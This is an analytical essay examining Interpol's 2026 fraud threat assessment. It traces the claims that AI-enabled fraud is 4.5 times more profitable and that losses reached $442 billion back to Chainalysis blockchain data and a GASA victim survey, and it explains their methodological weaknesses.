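# Interpol's 2026 financial fraud assessment and the claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

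## What Interpol published and where its figures come from

Interpol, the international police organisation, published the second edition of its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* on 16 March 2026. The first came out in 2024. News outlets later repeated three claims from the new edition. Interpol wrote that AI-enabled fraud is estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. AI-enabled fraud means fraud in which criminals use artificial intelligence for some part of the work, such as writing messages, cloning voices or choosing victims. Interpol also put the world's losses to fraud in 2025 at $442 billion and warned that AI systems can now run a fraud from start to finish. It took all three claims from outside organisations, which it named in footnotes.

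### Interpol and its alerts

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, is an intergovernmental body with 196 member countries. Interpol says it lets their police forces share and search data on crimes and criminals, and gives them technical and operational help. A General Secretariat, headquartered in Lyon, runs the daily work. Police in each member country run a National Central Bureau, which deals with the Secretariat and with other countries' bureaus.

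Much of what they exchange consists of Notices and Diffusions. A Notice is an alert or a request for cooperation that the Secretariat publishes to all member countries when a national bureau asks for it. Interpol describes a Red Notice as a request for police to find and arrest a wanted person. A Diffusion serves the same purposes, but a national bureau sends it directly to some or all of the other countries, according to Interpol's *About Notices*. Both carry identity details, such as a photograph or fingerprints, and judicial information, such as the charge and the arrest warrant (Interpol, 2025). The 54 per cent rise in fraud-related Notices and Diffusions that Interpol reports between 2024 and 2025 is therefore a rise in police requests, which may or may not have kept pace with the number of frauds.

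### What the assessment covers

The assessment covers fraud against individuals and private entities in 2024 and 2025. It excludes fraud against governments and public administration, such as false tax returns or benefit claims. It describes nine types of fraud, ranging from fake investments to staged car accidents. One is sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish explicit images of a victim, real or AI-generated, unless the victim pays. Sextortion is blackmail, so it fits a little awkwardly under a definition of fraud based on "deceptive actions". The practical reason for including it is that offenders combine it with fraud.

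The type of fraud that police most often brought to Interpol was business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get an employee to send company money to the wrong account. In a 2023 case that Interpol cites, a workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million after a payment was redirected by an email that seemed to come from its investment manager. Interpol doesn't mention AI in its account of the case, and BEC doesn't require it.

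In romance baiting, a fraudster builds a false relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The scheme is common in scam centres, which are sites where many people, often trafficked and held by force, carry out online fraud. Interpol began monitoring these centres in 2022, when they were concentrated in Southeast Asia, and has since received reports of new ones in the Middle East and North Africa, Central America and West Africa. It likens the European centres to boiler rooms, offices where salespeople push bad investments over the telephone, and seldom connects them with trafficking.

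A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on vast amounts of text so that it can write fluent messages and keep up a conversation. A deepfake is AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Fraud-as-a-service is the sale or rental of ready-made fraud tools to people who could not build them. Those tools may contain AI, but many are simpler, such as templates for a fake bank website.

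### How Interpol compiled it

Interpol drew on its own databases and on its member countries, international organisations, academics and private companies. It also used what it called publicly available information from trusted sources "where appropriate", and most of the AI figures came from this public information. The United Kingdom helped to fund the work.

The assessment's second page carries a notice that the report "has not been formally edited" and that its content does not necessarily reflect Interpol's views or policies. Such disclaimers are routine, but this report does contain editing errors. One page gives the number of nationalities among scam-centre victims as "more than 80" and another as "nearly 80". A footnote misspells Feedzai, the company that co-produced the survey behind the $442 billion figure, as "Freedzai". A passage on how language models let unskilled criminals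 run BEC campaigns cites note 40, but the notes stop at 37. The intended source is probably the August 2024 Interpol cybercrime report cited at the foot of that page. These errors are small, but they are a reason not to assume that an editor checked each sentence against its source.

The first edition was for law enforcement use only, so what outsiders know of it comes mainly from the statement that Interpol (2024) issued at its launch in London. Interpol already listed AI there, along with large language models, cryptocurrencies and rented tools for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and ransomware (locking a victim's files until they pay). It argued that together these let criminals run more professional frauds at little cost and without advanced technical skill. Jürgen Stock, then Secretary General, warned that with the development of AI and cryptocurrencies the situation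 would only get worse without urgent action. The statement gave no figure for AI's contribution, and it found that police urgently needed better data. The 2026 edition makes much the same general argument but adds the multiplier and a new emphasis on agents.

### The AI claims and their footnotes

Interpol has some evidence of its own about AI. It has observed a rise in fake kidnappings, in which criminals support a ransom demand with AI-generated pictures or video of a relative. Member countries reported more "synthetic" identities, which mix a real person's details with fake ones generated by AI. Reports from every region mentioned deepfakes in sextortion cases. An international police body is well placed to know about such things, but Interpol did not give the number of cases, their share of all fraud, or how investigators established that a criminal had used AI.

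Interpol took the figures from other organisations. The 4.5 comes from Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency payments on public blockchains (shared ledgers that anyone can inspect). Asia Times republished the Chainalysis post in full. The $442 billion comes from *Global State of Scams* (2025), a survey by Feedzai and the non-profit Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA). Interpol cited Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) for the claim about agents. The report describes how criminals had misused Anthropic's Claude models. The claim about how little audio a voice clone requires comes from a press release by Group-IB, a security company based in Singapore.

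| Claim in the assessment | Source in Interpol's footnote | What the source's publisher sells |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable | Chainalysis, blog post, 13 January 2026 | Blockchain tracing and fraud detection |
| Global losses were $442 billion in 2025 | GASA and Feedzai, survey, October 2025 | Feedzai: fraud prevention for banks; GASA is a non-profit |
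| AI agents can plan and run whole fraud schemes | Anthropic, misuse report, August 2025 | AI models, including the one the criminals misused |
| Ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice | Group-IB, press release, 20 January 2026 | Cybersecurity and fraud protection |

In each case Interpol's wording goes somewhat further than the source's. Chainalysis had compared cryptocurrency scams whose wallets had visibly paid a seller of AI tools with scams whose wallets had not, and its post reported "4.5 times more revenue per scam" for the first group. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), the company's head of cyber threat intelligence repeated the phrase to a US Senate committee a day later. Profit is the revenue left after the criminals have paid for staff, tools and money laundering, and payments arriving in a wallet don't show those costs. Interpol may not have made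 the change from revenue to profit itself, though. *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026), a PYMNTS news report published the same day as the post, already attributes the words "more profitable" to Chainalysis.

The change of scope is at least as large a step. Chainalysis measured only cryptocurrency scams, while Interpol applied the figure to AI-enabled financial fraud in general, which includes BEC, insurance fraud and all other fraud that moves through ordinary banks. Interpol also cited the figure as the reason AI-enabled fraud is "very likely" to expand, which Chainalysis had not done.

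The $442 billion comes from a GASA and Feedzai survey that asked 46,000 adults in 42 markets how much they had lost to scams in the previous twelve months. GASA and Feedzai labelled the resulting world total "estimated". They published it on 7 October 2025, so the twelve months must have started in 2024 and cannot have included the end of 2025, yet Interpol's key findings give the sum as losses "in 2025 alone". The web link in Interpol's fuller footnote leads to GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), which announces the survey but does not include the $442 billion. That figure is in the full report.

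The sentence about agents is the closest to its source in wording, but it may also change the meaning the most. Interpol wrote that AI agents can carry out "entire fraud schemes", and listed the steps: reconnaissance, stealing credentials, breaking into systems, selecting valuable data, working out the best ransom and composing "visually alarming" ransom notes. Those steps follow Anthropic's account of a single criminal who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the owners. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic on the "visually alarming ransom notes" that Claude generated. Interpol introduced its footnote with "For an example see", but cited only this case. In it, an agent did a great deal of the work of breaking in and demanding money, but little of that work consisted of deceiving anybody.

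Group-IB wrote that attackers harvest "as little as 10 seconds of audio" to make convincing voice clones. Interpol repeated that figure and added that such clones let criminals get past authentication systems and impersonate people "with accuracy". Neither addition is in the press release. In its key findings, Interpol changed the ten seconds to "mere seconds" and extended the claim to faces as well as voices.

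Many of these sources have a commercial interest in their findings, which does not make the findings wrong. Much of this information would not exist if nobody could sell a product based on it. Chainalysis, for example, can see payments to AI vendors because tracing payments is its business. Its post ends by recommending, among other things, that banks and cryptocurrency businesses adopt detection systems such as its own, Alterya. Feedzai provides AI for fraud prevention, and its chief executive used the foreword to the survey to argue that AI "must become the standard" in that field. Anthropic's position is more mixed, since a report on the misuse of Claude is awkward publicity but also shows that the company is watching for misuse. Group-IB lists Interpol among the agencies it works with, and its press release quotes Craig Jones, a former Interpol director of cybercrime. A reader who sees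 the ten-second figure first from Group-IB and then from Interpol may take the second as independent confirmation, when it is the same claim repeated.

### From estimate to headline

The 4.5 figure appears only once in the assessment, on page 17, preceded by the words "estimated to be". The key findings near the front include a paragraph on AI that covers cloned voices, agents and sextortion but omits the figure.

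Interpol launched the assessment at the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna, which it organised with the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. In the accompanying press release, Interpol (2026) listed the multiplier first among the key findings and stated it without the hedge: "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods." The press release does not include the $442 billion figure, which is in the assessment's key findings.

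On page 14, Interpol explains that under-reporting makes losses hard to measure and writes that "one estimate suggests" a total of $442 billion. Journalists still picked up the figure. A story from the Indian news agency PTI, published by ThePrint as *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026), opened by attributing to Interpol the statement that over $442 billion had been "siphoned off" from the global economy. PTI added the word "over" and presented the estimate as an amount that had actually been taken.

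PTI also added a causal link that Interpol had not made. Interpol's press release gave the 4.5 figure and described agents that can run complete campaigns in adjacent sentences. PTI joined the two with "as", implying that fraud with AI was 4.5 times more profitable because agents could now run whole campaigns. Nothing in Chainalysis's post supports that. Chainalysis tracked customers of vendors that sold face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

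Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* is more careful than its headline and quotes Interpol's warning about under-reporting at length. But "climb" implies an earlier, lower total, and Interpol gave none. The article also attributes the 4.5 multiplier to what "investigators believe". Analysts at a software company calculated it, and Interpol gave no indication that any police investigator had checked it against a case file.

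## Blockchain tracing and the 4.5 figure

Crypto scams that had visibly paid a seller of AI tools took in $3.2 million each on average, and those that had not took in $719,000. Chainalysis divided the first average by the second to get 4.5. Both averages depend on earlier judgements about which wallets belong to which scam.

### From a wallet to a scam

A blockchain records the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of each payment. An address works like an account number, and a wallet is the software that controls one or more addresses. The blockchain doesn't record names or reasons for payment, so Chainalysis has to work those out.

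Chainalysis analysts start with an address already connected to a fraud, for example because a victim reported sending money there. Charities supply some of the leads. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that Chainalysis works with one, the International Justice Mission, to identify wallets belonging to particular scam centres. In one case, a trafficking victim held in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, paid a ransom in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis traced the payment to a central wallet, where it mixed with hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

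Analysts work outwards from the first address, looking at who else paid it, where the money went next and which other addresses the same people seem to control. On Bitcoin, a standard rule is that if several addresses jointly fund one payment, they probably have the same owner. But scammers have largely moved on from Bitcoin. Stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar) made up 84 per cent of verified payments into fraud in 2025, according to *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, a summary by the rival tracing company TRM Labs. On the blockchains that carry most stablecoins, a payment normally comes from a single address, so the Bitcoin rule doesn't help and analysts rely more on patterns of behaviour.

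Chainalysis used to count only addresses that it had documents linking to a particular criminal entity. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), its annual survey, the company explained that for some types of crime it now also counts addresses flagged by a system called Signals. Signals applies rules of thumb to payment data to assign an unknown address to a suspected category, with confidence ranging from "likely" to "almost certain". This adds scams that nobody has documented, but it involves some guesswork. Chainalysis did not say in the January post or the testimony whether the AI comparison includes scams that only Signals had identified.

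Outside checks on this kind of work are rare. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, describes an academic test of Chainalysis's data against three criminal services whose addresses the researchers already knew. The company rarely labelled an address wrongly, with false positive rates between 0.01 and 0.15 per cent, but it missed many addresses that did belong to the services. It had found 95 per cent of the sampled addresses of Wall Street Market and 79 per cent of those of Hansa Market, both illegal online marketplaces, but only 25 per cent of those of BestMixer, a service designed to hide where money came from. None of the three was a scam, and Marrinan calls the sample tiny compared with the company's whole dataset. Still, one would expect roughly this pattern of few wrong labels and many missed addresses from a company whose evidence has to stand up in court.

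Those gaps could bias the AI comparison. Suppose two scams are the same size, but Chainalysis has identified nearly all of one scam's wallets and only a quarter of the other's. The first scam will appear to have more revenue. It will also be more likely to show a payment to an AI seller, because more of its payments are visible. This would create some association between AI purchases and high revenue even if the tools had no effect.

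### The $17 billion total

Chainalysis counted at least $14 billion sent to crypto scams in 2025 and forecasts that this count will rise to the $17 billion reported in headlines. Every year the company identifies more wallets that were already active and adds their past receipts to the totals for earlier years. It first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion. The post that Asia Times republished gives the average increase between one report and the next as 24 per cent, which would raise $14 billion to $17.4 billion. About $3 billion of the forecast is therefore an estimate of payments to wallets that Chainalysis had not yet found. TechRepublic's headline, *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025*, omits the distinction between the count and the forecast and attributes the losses to AI.

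TRM Labs observed roughly $35 billion going to fraud schemes in the same year, twice Chainalysis's forecast and two and a half times its count. Both companies read public ledgers, so the difference must come largely from which wallets each has identified and what each counts as a scam.

The way wallets are grouped into operations affects the average per operation more than the total. If ten wallets run by one gang count as one operation, the average is ten times what it would be if they counted as ten. Large gangs with many wallets are the hardest to classify, and Chainalysis did not explain in the post or the testimony how it separates one operation from another.

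### Finding the AI buyers

The sellers of AI tools in the comparison are Chinese vendors who take cryptocurrency and often advertise on the messaging app Telegram. Many of them traded through Huione Guarantee, a marketplace affiliated with a Cambodian conglomerate. Once Chainalysis has identified a seller's wallet, it can see every payment the wallet has received.

The company showed how this works in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. One seller on Huione Guarantee advertised "face-changing services" for $200 worth of cryptocurrency. The analysts found several payments to the seller's wallet that matched this price, and described the senders as likely buyers of the software and potential scammers. They then traced the senders' other transactions. A wallet they labelled AI Software Buyer 4 paid the seller on 22 October. It received its first proceeds from a romance-baiting scam (Chainalysis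 uses the older name, "pig butchering") three days later, and more six days after that.

For the 2026 comparison, Chainalysis classed every scam with a visible link of this kind as AI-linked and compared these scams with all the others.

Chainalysis published no sample sizes in either the post or the testimony, so there could have been 2,000 AI-linked operations or 20. With 20, one very large operation could account for most of the average. Chainalysis also didn't give a margin of error, the period over which it added up each operation's revenue, the smallest payment that counts as a link, or whether a payment through an intermediate wallet counts.

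The missing time period matters because an operation could have earned most of its $3 million before it bought a face-swapping tool. The published description doesn't rule out counting all of that money as revenue of an AI-linked operation.

### What the comparison found

| Measure | AI-linked operations | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
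| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Half the operations earn more than the median and half earn less, so a few very large scams can raise the average a lot while barely changing the median. That seems to have happened here. A scam earning the median $518 a day would need 1,388 days, nearly four years, to take in $719,000. An AI-linked operation earning $4,838 a day would need 661 days to reach $3.2 million. Some scams may last that long, but it is more likely that a small number of very large operations pull both averages well above the typical case. If so, adding or removing a handful of them from Chainalysis's data could noticeably change the 4.5 figure.

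Very large operations can't explain the whole gap, however, because the gap between the medians is even wider. Burns Koven also told the committee that 76 per cent of AI-linked operations fell in the "high-value/high-volume quadrant" of a chart, meaning they had both high daily revenue and many transfers. Chainalysis did not say where it drew the chart's dividing lines. If it drew them at the medians for all scams, at most half of all scams could fall in that quadrant, so 76 per cent would be a high share. The typical AI-linked operation seems to have been much busier, and to have earned much more, than the typical scam without a visible AI link.

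### Revenue and profit

All these figures are revenue. The ratio of profits is the ratio of revenues multiplied by the ratio of the two profit margins (the share of revenue that the criminals keep), and nobody has measured either margin.

The revenue ratio of 4.5 equals the profit ratio only if AI-linked operations and other scams have the same profit margin. If AI-linked operations keep 40 per cent of their revenue and other scams keep 60 per cent, their average profits are $1.28 million and $431,000, a ratio of 3.0. If the margins are swapped, the profits are $1.92 million and $288,000, a ratio of 6.7. Either case is plausible, because a large operation may have to pay guards and rent a building, while AI may let it employ fewer people.

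"More profitable" can also mean a higher return on each dollar spent. A supermarket chain makes more money than a corner shop but may not earn more per dollar of costs. If AI-linked operations have the same margins as other scams, they are bigger but no more profitable in this sense.

Interpol also applied the figure, which came from crypto scams, to fraud in general. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) defends using blockchain data more widely on the grounds that the same actors, tactics and incentives drive crime whether or not it involves cryptocurrency, so blockchain trends are "a reasonable proxy". That argument is fair for the direction of change but much less convincing for a specific multiple. A business email compromise gang may live for a year on one transfer of several million dollars, so there is little reason to expect it to gain from AI in the same proportion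 as a scam that collects 35 payments a day.

### AI users in the comparison group

The comparison also counts many scams that use AI as "other", a problem Chainalysis itself acknowledged. Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain, and others presumably use free ones. The post described the buyers visible on the blockchain as "a subset" of AI users, and a day later Burns Koven called them "a significant subset", but neither gave a figure for their share.

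The 4.5 figure could be too low if some of the comparison group used AI undetected. For example, if a tenth of the group did so and earned an average of $3.2 million each, like the visible buyers, the other nine-tenths would average about $443,000 and the true ratio would be 7.2.

But this correction has a limit. If hidden AI users made up 22 per cent of the comparison group and earned $3.2 million each, they would account for almost the entire $719,000 average, and everyone else would have earned next to nothing. If they made up half the group, they could have averaged at most $1.44 million. Chainalysis expects virtually all scams to use AI before long, so a share well above a fifth is plausible. In that case, the visible buyers earn far more than other criminals who use AI, and something besides AI must explain the difference.

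One possible explanation is the kind of criminal who buys on Chinese-language Telegram channels. These customers are likely to include Southeast Asia's professional gangs, which have compounds and their own money launderers. The other scams are run by everyone else, including lone fraudsters with fake giveaways.

### Bigger operations buy more tools

A selection effect is a difference between two groups that comes from who ended up in each group rather than from the thing being studied. For example, companies with a private jet earn more than companies without one, probably because companies that already earn more can afford jets.

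Chainalysis's own figures on two other purchases are the strongest reason to suspect a selection effect here. Burns Koven told the committee that scams using phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites) were "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. For scams using social media accounts bought in bulk, the figure was 238. She did not define the phrase, but it presumably means revenue.

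Some phishing kits cost under $500, according to the post in Asia Times, and Lighthouse, a large Chinese-language vendor, took about $1.5 million from over 7,000 deposits in three years, or roughly $200 each. If buying a kit multiplied a scammer's income by 688, it would be hard to explain why any scammer was still without one. Kits surely cause part of the difference in income, since one toll-road scam allegedly sent 330,000 text messages in a day, which nobody does by hand. But most of the difference is probably because serious operations buy kits and small ones don't bother.

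The same reasoning applies to AI tools, and the AI multiple is by far the smallest of the three. The purchases also overlap. Chainalysis mapped payments among scams and vendors on Huione Guarantee in 2024 and found 2,345 transfers between them, with the scams paying mainly for social media services. An operation with an AI tool may well have bulk accounts and a phishing kit too, and the published AI multiple includes whatever those contribute.

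Selection alone can create a large gap in average revenue between operations that use AI and those that don't. In an invented example, 900 small operations earn $0.3 million each and 100 large ones earn $5 million each. AI has no effect on anyone's revenue, but half of the large operations buy AI tools because they have bigger budgets, while only 6 per cent of the small ones do.

| | Small operations | Large operations | Total revenue | Average revenue |
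|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI tools | 54 | 50 | $266.2 million | $2.56 million |
| Do not buy | 846 | 50 | $503.8 million | $0.56 million |

The buyers average 4.55 times as much as the non-buyers, although the tools are worthless. The difference would disappear if an analyst compared buyers with non-buyers of the same size.

The example doesn't reproduce the ninefold gap that Chainalysis found between median daily revenues. Slightly more than half the buyers are small, so the median buyer earns $0.3 million, the same as the median non-buyer. But if 5 per cent of the small operations buy AI tools, rather than 6 per cent, there are 45 small buyers and 50 large ones. The median buyer is then a large operation earning $5 million, nearly 17 times the median for non-buyers, and the ratio of averages is 5.0. Selection can therefore produce a gap in the medians as easily as a gap in the averages.

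None of this proves that AI tools are worthless. With the same 1,000 operations, quite different effects of AI lead to much the same ratio, depending on who buys:

| Small operations that buy | Large operations that buy | What AI does to a buyer's revenue | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | Nothing | 4.6 |
| 10% | 50% | Raises it by 30% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50% | Doubles it | 4.4 |
| 50% | 50% | Multiplies it by 4.5 | 4.5 |

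Reading the 4.5 as the effect of AI means assuming the last row, in which small scams are as likely as large ones to buy AI tools. Given the figures for phishing kits and bulk accounts, that row is the least believable of the four.

### The case for a real effect

There are good reasons to think that AI raises fraud revenue by some amount. According to TRM Labs, AI lets fraud grow with computing power instead of headcount. A language model can handle hundreds of conversations at once, far more than a person can, in whatever languages the victims speak.

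The transfer counts fit this account. AI-linked operations received nine times as many payments a day as other scams, and Chainalysis concluded that AI was letting scammers reach and manage more victims at the same time. Since these are daily figures, the gap can't be due only to AI-linked operations having been around for longer. But blockchain data doesn't show how many people work for each operation, so those linked to AI could be receiving more payments because they have more workers. The number of transfers also doesn't show the number of victims, because a victim of romance baiting may pay many times.

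Another Chainalysis finding suggests that people still do much of the work. Since about 2022, receipts from romance baiting have dropped notably during the seven-day public holiday for Chinese New Year. The company presented this as evidence that the gangs are in East and Southeast Asia. The drop is also a little surprising if software is running the conversations, since software could continue them through the holiday. Chainalysis did not say whether the drop has become smaller as AI has spread.

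The evidence that AI leads to larger payments is weaker. The average payment to a crypto scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, and payments to impersonation scams grew by more than 600 per cent, but both figures include scams that did not use AI. In 2024, the average deposit in romance baiting fell by 55 per cent while the number of deposits rose by nearly 210 per cent, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. AI sellers on Huione Guarantee were already growing very fast by then. Chainalysis suggested that scammers were spending less time on each target and going after more of them.

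Chainalysis's own numbers offer little support for its further claim that the higher revenue of AI-linked operations shows that AI makes scams more persuasive. Dividing median daily revenue by average daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for AI-linked operations and $133 for the others. The calculation is rough, since it mixes a median with an average, and neither result is a real payment size. But if AI-linked operations were getting much more out of each payment, a larger difference would probably show up. Experiments are a better test of whether AI persuades people, because the researcher decides who receives the AI's messages.

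The best published evidence on timing comes from the 2025 report, in which Chainalysis compared the receipts of AI sellers on Huione Guarantee with those of five large romance-baiting scams. When the sellers' receipts rose, the scams' receipts rose 2 to 11 days later. The sellers' receipts rose again 20 to 27 days after that, which the company took as a sign that scammers were reinvesting their proceeds in AI.

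The 2-to-11-day lag fits the idea that the tools bring in money. The 20-to-27-day lag suggests that criminals buy tools because they have money, which would create a selection effect. Both may be happening. But the two lags add up to between 22 and 38 days, or about a month. If both series follow a monthly cycle, for example because rent and wages are due at the same time each month, the same pattern could appear without either series affecting the other. Chainalysis did not report how strong the pattern was or how it chose the five scams.

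The speed is also slightly suspicious, because AI Software Buyer 4 received scam proceeds three days after paying for a tool. TRM Labs describes AI chat systems that keep a profile of a romance-baiting victim over weeks of contact, so the money may well have come from somebody the scammers had started cultivating long before the purchase.

### Later figures from 2026

Chainalysis repeated the 4.5 figure in a report of 17 June 2026 on approval phishing, in which scammers trick people into giving them standing permission to empty a wallet. AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* relays the January figures of $14 billion, $17 billion and 4.5 from that report, with no new comparison behind them. It says "profitable" although the data are revenue, and notes that Chainalysis did not break down which AI tools the scammers used. It also describes the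 AI-assisted scams as "incorporating AI-generated content, automation, or other AI-assisted techniques". Establishing that would require examining how the scams worked, but the January comparison identified them by their payments to sellers.

The index that TRM Labs published in August 2026 measures how far AI has spread through crypto crime and has no figure comparable to the 4.5. It gives scams, hacking, ransomware and the drug trade each a score out of 100, based on how common AI is in that type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced the use is. The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, and scams scored highest. Where TRM Labs can't measure the use of AI directly, its experts assess it, so the score is partly informed opinion.

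The figures behind the score are more informative than the score itself. The share of scam reports that mention AI has grown about 25-fold since 2022, but much of that growth comes from victims who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT to look into a scam they had already encountered. When TRM Labs counted only reports in which AI was part of the scam, the growth was about 13-fold. TRM Labs considers even this a conservative floor, because many victims never realise that a criminal used AI on them. The growth may also be overstated, because people have heard much more about deepfakes than they had in 2022 and are quicker to suspect one.

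The 13-fold figure also includes scams that merely use AI as bait. TRM Labs found that 17 per cent of crypto scams with active websites claim to sell AI products, such as automatic trading programs. A fake trading program may contain no AI, and selling one is AI-enabled fraud only if the criminals also use AI to help run the scam.

TRM Labs found that reported losses to deepfake scams in 2026 had already exceeded the total for 2025 by 263 per cent. It also found that reported losses to AI scams rose roughly 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warned that this increase reflects a very small base and one unusually large report. Both figures support the view that AI is becoming more common in fraud, or at least that victims report it more often, but they don't show whether a given scam earns more because of it.

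### Evidence that could separate effect from selection

Chainalysis probably has most of the data for a much better test. It can see when an operation first paid an AI seller and what the operation received each day before and after. It could compare each AI-linked operation's revenue in, say, the three months before the first purchase with its revenue in the three months after.

That would still not be quite enough, because an operation that is buying software is probably growing anyway. The buyers need to be compared with scams of the same type and size, growing at the same rate, that didn't buy AI tools at the time. If the buyers start growing faster only after the purchase, that is good evidence of an effect, but if they were already growing faster, it looks more like selection. Chainalysis could run the same test on phishing kits and bulk accounts, and could check whether AI makes a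 difference among operations that already have both.

The sudden loss of a seller would also be useful, since customers would lose their tools for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. Huione Guarantee closed after the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system, but many of its vendors' customers may never have lost their tools. Burns Koven told the committee that the vendors carried on elsewhere with their operations "largely uninterrupted".

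Simple additions to the published figures would help, such as the number of operations in each group, the median revenue per operation and the ratio without the ten largest scams. Hidden AI users and profit margins are harder to measure because blockchains don't record them. Measuring them would require the records that police seize from scam centres, including payroll.

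## Victim surveys and the $442 billion estimate

Most fraud leaves no record on a public blockchain, so researchers usually estimate losses by asking a sample of people how much they lost and scaling the answers up to the whole population. GASA and Feedzai arrived at their $442 billion estimate this way. The method works much less well for fraud losses than for simple counts, such as how many people own a bicycle, because most people lost nothing to fraud and a few lost a great deal.

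### The 2025 survey

The market research company Opinium ran the survey for GASA, using a 15-minute online questionnaire. Respondents came from research panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. Most markets had 1,000 respondents, the United States had 2,500 and Ireland had 500. Opinium set quotas for age, gender and region and weighted the answers to match each market's adult population. These steps make the sample resemble the population on those three measures, but they can't bring in people who are rarely online.

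In the results GASA announced on 7 October 2025, 57 per cent of adults had experienced a scam in the past twelve months and 23 per cent had lost money. Both figures are described as worldwide, but they are close to simple averages over the respondents, 38 per cent of whom lived in Europe. Belgium, with 1,000 respondents, has as much weight as India. In Asia, where most of the world's people live, 19 per cent had lost money.

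Nicholas Court, the acting director of Interpol's financial crime centre, contributed a page to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), which Interpol cited five months later. He wrote that he was "pleased to support this important publication".

### From answers to billions

At the back of the report, GASA shows its calculation for the United States. Of 2,500 respondents, 558 (22.3 per cent) had lost money. The country has about 267 million adults, so GASA estimated that 59.6 million had lost money. It multiplied that number by the average loss in the sample, $1,086.70, and got $64.8 billion.

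GASA did the same for the other markets and added up the results. It did not scale the total up to the rest of the world, so the $442 billion covers only the 42 markets in the survey, although GASA wrote in the report's key findings that the money "has been lost to scams worldwide". In its policy agenda, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2026) used the more accurate wording, "across the 42 countries surveyed". An estimate for the whole world would have been higher, but not hugely so, since the 42 markets include China, India, the United States, Indonesia and Brazil and are home to well over half of the world's population.

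Interpol dated these losses to 2025, but Opinium surveyed its American respondents between 26 February and 14 March 2025 and asked about the previous twelve months, about ten of which fell in 2024. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), by the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, dates the losses to 2024–25, which fits the survey period better.

The total also covers a different set of frauds from Interpol's assessment. GASA asked adults about their own money, so it missed most of what companies lose, including nearly all business email compromise. But it counted some things that many people wouldn't call fraud losses. GASA told respondents to include money they had since got back, and 30 per cent of those who lost money had recovered at least part of it. One American respondent described a "shopping scam" in which a product ordered from a seemingly reliable company never arrived. The company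 may have been fake, or a real business that failed to deliver.

GASA doesn't report any survey question about whether the scammer had used AI. The $442 billion therefore includes every kind of scam, with and without AI, and there is no way to separate out the AI share.

### What one answer can do

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) published another example, for France, seven months later in *Measuring What Matters*, a May 2026 note on method. Of 2,410 respondents, 129 had lost money. GASA scaled the 129 up to 2,901,896 adults, multiplied by an average loss of €1,573 and printed a total of €4,654,687,678.

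The multiplication actually gives about €4.56 billion. GASA seems to have swapped two digits, because €4,564,687,678 would match the average loss almost to the cent. The €90 million difference matters little because the estimate's uncertainty is far larger.

Each of the 129 people represented about 22,500 French adults. Together they reported losing roughly €203,000, and the national estimate is that sum multiplied by 22,500. If one more respondent had reported a loss of €100,000, the estimate would have risen by about €2.25 billion, or nearly half. In the American survey each respondent represented about 107,000 adults, so a single loss of $100,000 would have added $10.7 billion.

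Such losses do happen. If one French adult in 5,000 lost €100,000 to fraud each year, about 10,800 people would lose a total of €1.08 billion. A random sample of 2,410 adults would have a 62 per cent chance of including none of them, and the estimate would then miss the whole amount. It would have a 30 per cent chance of including exactly one, which would add €2.25 billion to the estimate, and an 8 per cent chance of including two or more, which would add at least €4.5 billion. The survey would therefore usually miss these losses, and otherwise more than double them.

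Dishonest and careless respondents create a further problem, which Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley described in their 2011 paper *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys*. The title refers to surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report far more female partners on average than women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages have to be equal. Much of the gap comes from a few men who give very large numbers.

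Florêncio and Herley argued that surveys of cybercrime losses have the same weakness, but worse. Nobody checks the answers, and the errors don't cancel out, because a person who lost nothing can claim a loss but can't report one below zero. They calculated that one false claim of $50,000 in a survey of 1,000 people adds $10 billion to an estimate for 200 million adults. In some of the surveys they reviewed, one or two respondents accounted for most of the estimated losses.

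GASA was aware of the danger, and in 2025 it excluded at least the top 2 per cent of the amounts reported, and up to 5 per cent in countries with many extreme answers. It said this meant removing up to 50 respondents. Fifty is 5 per cent of a full sample of 1,000, but only about 200 people in a typical sample of that size had lost any money. In some countries, then, GASA may have removed about a quarter of the victims, starting with those who had lost the most.

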